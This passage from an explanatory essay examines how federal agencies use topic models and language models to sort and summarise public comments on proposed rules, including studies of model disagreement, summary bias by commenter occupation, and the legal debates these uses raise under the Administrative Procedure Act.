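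Livermore and colleagues conclude from the two analyses of the first round that the analyst's discretion is one of the dangers of topic models. Even experienced people are often unsure how to interpret the output, so an analyst can push the results in a favoured direction. They think the danger is greatest when the analyst is a government body, and they want oversight institutions to set standards. An agency usually wants to keep the rule it has proposed, so it has a motive to choose whichever count makes the opposition look small. It could make this harder by publishing the results with and without duplicates, along with the code and a link from each topic to its comments.

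In Sunlight's second analysis, software grouped the form letters, and the analysts could then classify 88% of the comments by reading 50 letters. When a campaign's letters share wording, this is an easier and more reliable way to measure support than scoring tone.

### What language models do better, and where they disagree

A language model can read the sentence about a "complete disgrace" as support for the plan, because it processes the words in context. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,260 comments about a 2016 Agriculture Department proposal on what shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits, the federal food aid once known as food stamps. Each model was asked whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, and to name the comment's main argument in one or two words. On the 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves,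 the models identified the position correctly 93% to 96% of the time. The study did not run a sentiment score on the same comments, so it does not show how much the models improve on that method.

The models agreed much less about what people were arguing. The average number of themes they sorted the comments into ranged from 137 to 237, depending on the model. All four models agreed on both position and theme for only 1.4% of the comments, even after the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings. For 78% of the comments, the models gave three or four different themes. Changing the model changed the themes more than rewording the instructions did.

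Najera and colleagues then gave the models a list of 17 categories that nutrition researchers had drawn up for the same docket. Full agreement rose to 29.9%. Depending on the model, the chosen category matched the human readers' choice for 41% to 70% of the comments. Mistral Medium scored lowest, although it had been the most accurate of the four at identifying positions when it could choose its own themes. An agency that tested only whether a model could tell supporters from opponents would therefore have missed its weakness at assigning categories.

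Some of the disagreement is harmless. A convenience store worker wrote that the rule would force shops to stock perishable food that would spoil. One model labelled this "small store burden" and another "inventory waste", and both are fair descriptions. A human reader labelled 40 comments, then changed 21 of those labels after seeing the models' labels. Nine of the new labels matched none of the themes the models had first proposed. With one reader and 40 comments, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that many comments make several points at once. Asking for a single main argument forces a choice between those points, which a topic model avoids by treating each comment as a mixture of topics.

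Najera and colleagues propose running several models and sending the comments on which they disagree to human readers. How much work this saves depends on which disagreements the agency sends for review. Even with the list of categories, the models differed on 883 of the 1,260 comments, so people would have to read 70% of them. If the agency sent only the comments with three or more themes or a disputed position, the number would fall to 266, or 21%. It would then miss any comment that all the models had misclassified in the same way.

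### Summaries and who the commenter appears to be

Several federal agencies already use AI to process comments, and a summary may be all that a senior official sees. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, tested whether summaries change with the commenter's apparent identity. They removed identifying details from 182 comments in an Interior Department docket and an EPA docket. They then added one of 16 names, chosen to suggest race and gender, and described the writer as either a financial analyst or a street vendor. Eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta produced over 106,000 summaries, including some of comments with added spelling and grammar mistakes.

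Only occupation had a consistent effect. When the writer was supposedly a street vendor, the summary was about 1% less similar in meaning to the original, and its language was simpler by 0.7 of a school grade. The drop in similarity appeared in all eight models and was about 0.9% for Google's and 1.3% for Anthropic's. Gender made no difference, and race had no consistent effect, though the study could have missed an effect of race because it used only two names for each combination of race and gender. The added mistakes had little effect, which is encouraging for people who write in a hurry or in a second language.

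An average difference of 1% would barely alter a description of thousands of comments, but individual failures could be more serious. In one case a model produced a detailed summary of an EPA comment with no occupation attached, but when the same comment was attributed to a street vendor, the summary included the statement that "no further substantive feedback was provided". If that comment had contained an objection the agency was legally bound to answer, an official relying on the summary would have missed it. Kim and colleagues tested general-purpose models with a one-line instruction, so agencies' own systems may do better or worse. Their similarity score measures whether two texts cover the same matters, so a summary could score well while getting a fact wrong.

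Kim and colleagues found that automatically removing occupations before summarising needed so much correction that people had to review all 182 comments. Removing occupations can also discard evidence, because a street vendor's account of a rule on street vending is worth more when the agency knows the writer's job.

Agencies also need a way to check summaries at scale, and a second language model may not be a reliable judge. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* describes opinions collected from 3,000 people on ten questions, and summaries of those opinions rated by 4,500 people. The raters considered how representative, informative and neutral each summary was, among other things. Ratings by language models matched the human ratings only weakly, while those from a smaller model trained on the human ratings came closer. An agency could collect similar ratings by sending its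 draft summary to a random sample of commenters and asking whether it includes their point.

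## Getting agencies to use the tools, and what that does for legitimacy

Software that finds patterns in comments can affect rulemaking only if agencies run it and act on the results, so Livermore and colleagues end the 2018 article by proposing a redesigned comment process and discussing who might persuade agencies to adopt it.

### A second round of comments

The redesign starts with the comment form, where software would summarise the proposed rule, link to background documents and prompt people for the kinds of information the agency can use. The first round of comments would close on a fixed date. During a pause, the agency would run topic models and sentiment analysis and build an interactive map of the comments, like the one the Sunlight Foundation made for net neutrality. In the second round, people would use the map to find points of agreement and disagreement, annotate one another's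 arguments and perhaps vote them up or down. The agency, or a more neutral body, would then analyse the discussion and write a final summary.

Livermore and colleagues write that the agency could use this summary to revise the rule and explain its choices, including those about values. They do not propose requiring this, so an agency could publish an excellent summary and ignore it.

At present a commenter can hardly tell whether thousands of people share a concern or nobody does. Livermore told the University of Virginia School of Law that he was particularly excited about a process in which people with different perspectives talk to each other as well as to the agency. He thought this might reduce polarisation.

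Few people may come back for a second round. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking* is the transcript of a Federalist Society panel held shortly before the Biden administration took office. Steve Balla, who later co-wrote the ACUS report with Livermore, told the panel that campaign organisers expect responses to plummet if they ask members for a personal story as well as a click. Returning weeks later to read strangers' comments would take more work than writing a personal story. The people who did return would probably be lobbyists and committed activists, and voting on comments would give campaigns another total to inflate.

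The second round would also come after the agency had made its main choices. Balla and Reeve Bull, then research director of ACUS, favoured more use of advance notices, which ask for views earlier. Livermore told the law school that even a perfect system of participation could not change the fact that agencies mostly make technical decisions. A well-run second round might improve the debate about values, but the rulemaking has little power to settle it.

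### Whether courts would require it

Lawsuits push agencies to find substantive comments but not to study the balance of opinion. In *U.S. Cellular v. FCC* (2001), for example, the federal appeals court in Washington said an agency does not have to follow the approach most commenters favour.

Livermore and colleagues suggest that a court could get round this by leaving an agency free to reject what commenters want but insisting that it consider their views properly. The standard for proper consideration could rise as methods improve. They cite *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), in which challengers argued that the Interior Department should have quantified the value of waiting for more information before it sold offshore oil leases. The court disagreed because agencies need not use methods at the frontier of science. It added that ignoring the method might have been irrational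 if the path to using it had been "well worn".

They rightly call the fit loose. The department won, so the remark about well-worn paths did not decide the case. The dispute was also about how to measure something that mattered to the leasing decision. By contrast, courts have said that an agency may disregard which side has more commenters, so a more accurate count would not make the number relevant.

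The analogy works better for facts. If 300 people mentioned in passing that a rule would close the only pharmacy in their town, that would be relevant on any reading of the APA, and a court might one day ask why the agency had not run a standard program that would have found those comments. Opponents could run the same program on the public docket to show that it finds them. But by the time of the panel, Livermore said he did not think change would come from the courts unless legislation changed. He wondered whether it would come from agencies, Congress, the White House, the states or other countries.

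### Whether the White House would

The 2018 article presents the White House as a likelier source of change. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules. The agencies lacked the skills at first and acquired them because they had to. A similar order, enforced through OIRA, could make agencies analyse the comments they receive.

Livermore and colleagues then question their own comparison with cost-benefit analysis, which gives a president information relevant to almost any rule. It is also too dense for most of the public to join the argument, and OIRA and the agencies discuss much of it in private. Comments are less useful for controlling agencies and harder to manage once people take an interest in them.

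A president might still want evidence of public support during a fight with Congress. Balla's research offers some evidence for this. Environmental groups told him and his colleagues that they organised mass comments on an Obama-era water rule so that EPA's leaders would have support to show a sceptical Congress. Farm and industry groups said they organised their own because they were "getting killed in the press". But a White House with this motive would want the analysis only when the comments were favourable. An order covering every major rule would remove that choice, which gives a president a reason not to sign it.

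Corcoran (2023) also compares the two tools, and argues that each can serve the practical purposes of the comment process while somewhat weakening its democratic legitimacy. As a remedy, Corcoran proposes applying the practices that scholars and officials developed to keep cost-benefit analysis transparent.

### What agencies adopted in 2025 and 2026

The White House did become the main force behind adoption, but its stated aim was efficiency, not better participation. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which contains OIRA, encouraged agencies to expand their use of AI, according to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses generative AI to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a proposed rule,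 according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee 2026), a Bloomberg report. The Transportation Department's AI plans describe software agents that categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

ProPublica notes that agencies had already used AI to categorise comments for years. Before that, contractors photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces, as Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

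The CDC's and the Transportation Department's tools do part of what Livermore and colleagues thought agencies had little incentive to do. This is probably because an agency that already uses a model to categorise every comment can also use it to identify each writer's position at almost no extra cost. An internal tally does little for commenters, though, unless the agency publishes it with enough detail for others to check.

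Some plans went much further than sorting comments. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that has since disbanded, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. Its plan allowed for 0.01 seconds of review per comment, according to Ascher and Lewis in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. At that rate, reviewing all 4.3 million comments on the Clean Power Plan would take about 12 hours. The Transportation Department also plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and its general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

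Outsiders have trouble finding out how agencies use AI. In *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez 2025), lawyers said environmental agencies had released little about how and when they used it. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network sued for records on whether the Education Department had used AI to review and answer comments. A 2022 law requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but an inventory doesn't necessarily show which rules a tool affected.

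Secrecy also makes it easier to manipulate results. At a panel covered by Government Executive, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could tell a model to discard any comment mentioning race or gender. His example was hypothetical, but he was concerned because DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT to pick out humanities grants related to diversity, with answers limited to under 120 characters.

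### Whether the APA allows it

Lawyers disagree about how far the APA's demand for reasoned decisions limits these uses. Courts require an agency that relies on a mathematical model to explain its assumptions and defend its method against challenge. Ascher and Lewis, of the legal policy group Governing for Impact, argue by the same reasoning that an agency that relies on a language model should explain how it chose the model, what instructions it gave and how it checked the output. They also note that the appeals court in Washington has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. A language model can also produce a skewed summary, and an official who approves the summary without reading it has not considered what it left out.

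Opaque models add to the problem. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation, said on the same panel as Walter that a court may struggle to review an agency's reasoning if nobody can trace the steps a model took.

Jones and Ünel, of the Institute for Policy Integrity, the think tank Livermore once directed, are less worried in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* They think the APA applies to the final rule and the agency's reasons for it, so a court is unlikely to ask how staff used AI if the rule rests on evidence and answers the significant comments. They compare this to agencies' existing use of contractors to summarise comments. But they accept that a judge who already distrusts an agency's reasons may rule against it on learning that a model helped to write them.

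The disagreement is narrower when agencies use the tools to read comments than when they use them to write rules. Ascher and Lewis mainly criticize officials who approve whatever a model produces, and they say that real human involvement would change their analysis. EPA says that people will supervise its comment-sorting software. The opacity of a model also matters less for reading comments, because anyone can compare its output with the docket. An opponent who finds a serious objection that the agency never answered can use it in court, whether a model or a contractor missed it. It is harder to prove that a summary of 30,000 letters is misleading, so lawsuits are a much weaker check on that problem.

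The practical difficulty is checking the model's output. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that agencies should not use a model where verifying its output would take as much effort as doing the job by hand. Ascher is unsure whether comment review passes this test. One suggestion is to run the model on a past rulemaking and compare its summary with the agency's own. This could overstate the model's ability, because its training data may include the published final rule. Another is to check whether the model's summary of new comments includes a sample that staff independently consider significant. This avoids the training data problem, but staff must first find those comments themselves.

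Both sides of the legal argument support disclosure. Jones and Ünel want agencies to name the model and invite comments on how they use it. Skerry, whose organisation opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking, wants agencies that use it anyway to disclose that they do. In a separate essay, Ascher doubts that the APA requires agencies to reveal every use, but suggests that commenters ask. An agency would probably owe a reasoned reply to a comment that made a legal case for disclosure.

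### Being heard by a machine

A lawful process may still leave people feeling ignored. Livermore and colleagues expect their redesign to add legitimacy, but the research linking acceptance of a decision to feeling heard was about human decision-makers. For the 2018 article, the researchers did not ask commenters how they would feel about software reading their comments.

There are reasons to think it would matter to them. Corcoran lists "the right to be taken seriously" among the functions of the comment process, and a parent who describes a child's asthma may want an official to know about it, not just have a program file the letter under health. Skerry quotes a related argument from Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*: the law treats written text as a sign of intellectual engagement, and language models have made reading, summarising and drafting much less work. A careful reply may therefore no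 longer show that somebody spent time on the comment.

Even before language models, few form letters reached a senior official. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's early months, points out that the use of contractors had already raised the question of who should do the government's "thinking work". The two-round design also gives commenters a human audience, since they would read and answer each other. If enough of them took part, they could still get some value from it even if they cared nothing about having a machine read their comments.

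An agency could study this without deceiving anyone. Staff would read a random sample of letters in full, tell each sender how the agency had handled their letter, and later ask the senders whether they accepted the final rule. The answers of people who had opposed the rule would be the most informative.

Livermore's remarks on the panel suggest that it isn't enough for people to feel heard, so a polished AI summary that no official acts on would fall short. He said agencies tell the public that their voices matter but focus mainly on technical comments. He thought they could deal with this honestly by either finding a way to make ordinary participation count or telling people plainly that a comment without legal or technical expertise is extremely unlikely to have any influence.

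Livermore was less troubled that commenters are unrepresentative. Voters also choose whether to take part, and he thought there was value in giving a voice to people who care strongly about an issue. That is a reasonable defence of letting them speak, but not of treating the CDC's tally of support and opposition as a measure of public opinion. For that purpose, Bull suggested a citizen jury, a small group chosen to reflect the population. Livermore saw its advantages but noted that few people could take part.

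### Whether EPA changes what commenters write about

The best recent evidence on whether comments have any effect comes from a study of EPA rules, *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao 2026). It used language models to extract separate obligations from proposed rules, such as a deadline or an emissions limit, and to match them with 70,075 comments. It then compared each obligation with its final version. Human checks of the extraction and matching agreed closely with the models.

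Of 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 rulemakings, only 684 had a matching comment. EPA revised 69% of those that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But much of this gap may reflect differences between rulemakings, since a contested rule can both attract more comments and change more. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 2.87, which includes both no effect and a near tripling of the odds.

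Opposition did not seem to make revision more likely. EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one supported, a difference that could be due to chance. Some obligations were in both groups. The law allows EPA to decide without counting the commenters on each side, and the figures are consistent with that, but they cannot show whether EPA found the arguments persuasive. A revision may also go against what the commenters wanted.

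Few obligations had a matching comment, so at least 89% of the revised ones had none. This figure probably understates the influence of comments, because more than half of EPA's comments consist only of an attachment, the format many organisations use, and Fan and Yao recovered text from just 1,634 of these. A revision prompted by a law firm's PDF could therefore be counted as having no matching comment. On the panel, Livermore raised a different difficulty. Agencies may avoid proposing rules that they expect to provoke mass opposition, and comparing proposed and final text cannot detect this.

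Fan and Yao also found that organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of the obligations that EPA only reworded, compared with 57% of those it changed in substance. This does not show that EPA listened more to individuals, because only 15 obligations were in the reworded group, organisations were identified from the titles of comments, and the pattern was inconclusive within single rulemakings. Fan and Yao think the inequality arises earlier, because not everyone has the resources to work out which obligation affects them and write about it in time. If they are right, the most useful part of the 2018 proposal may be the improved comment form, which would explain the rule to people before they write.
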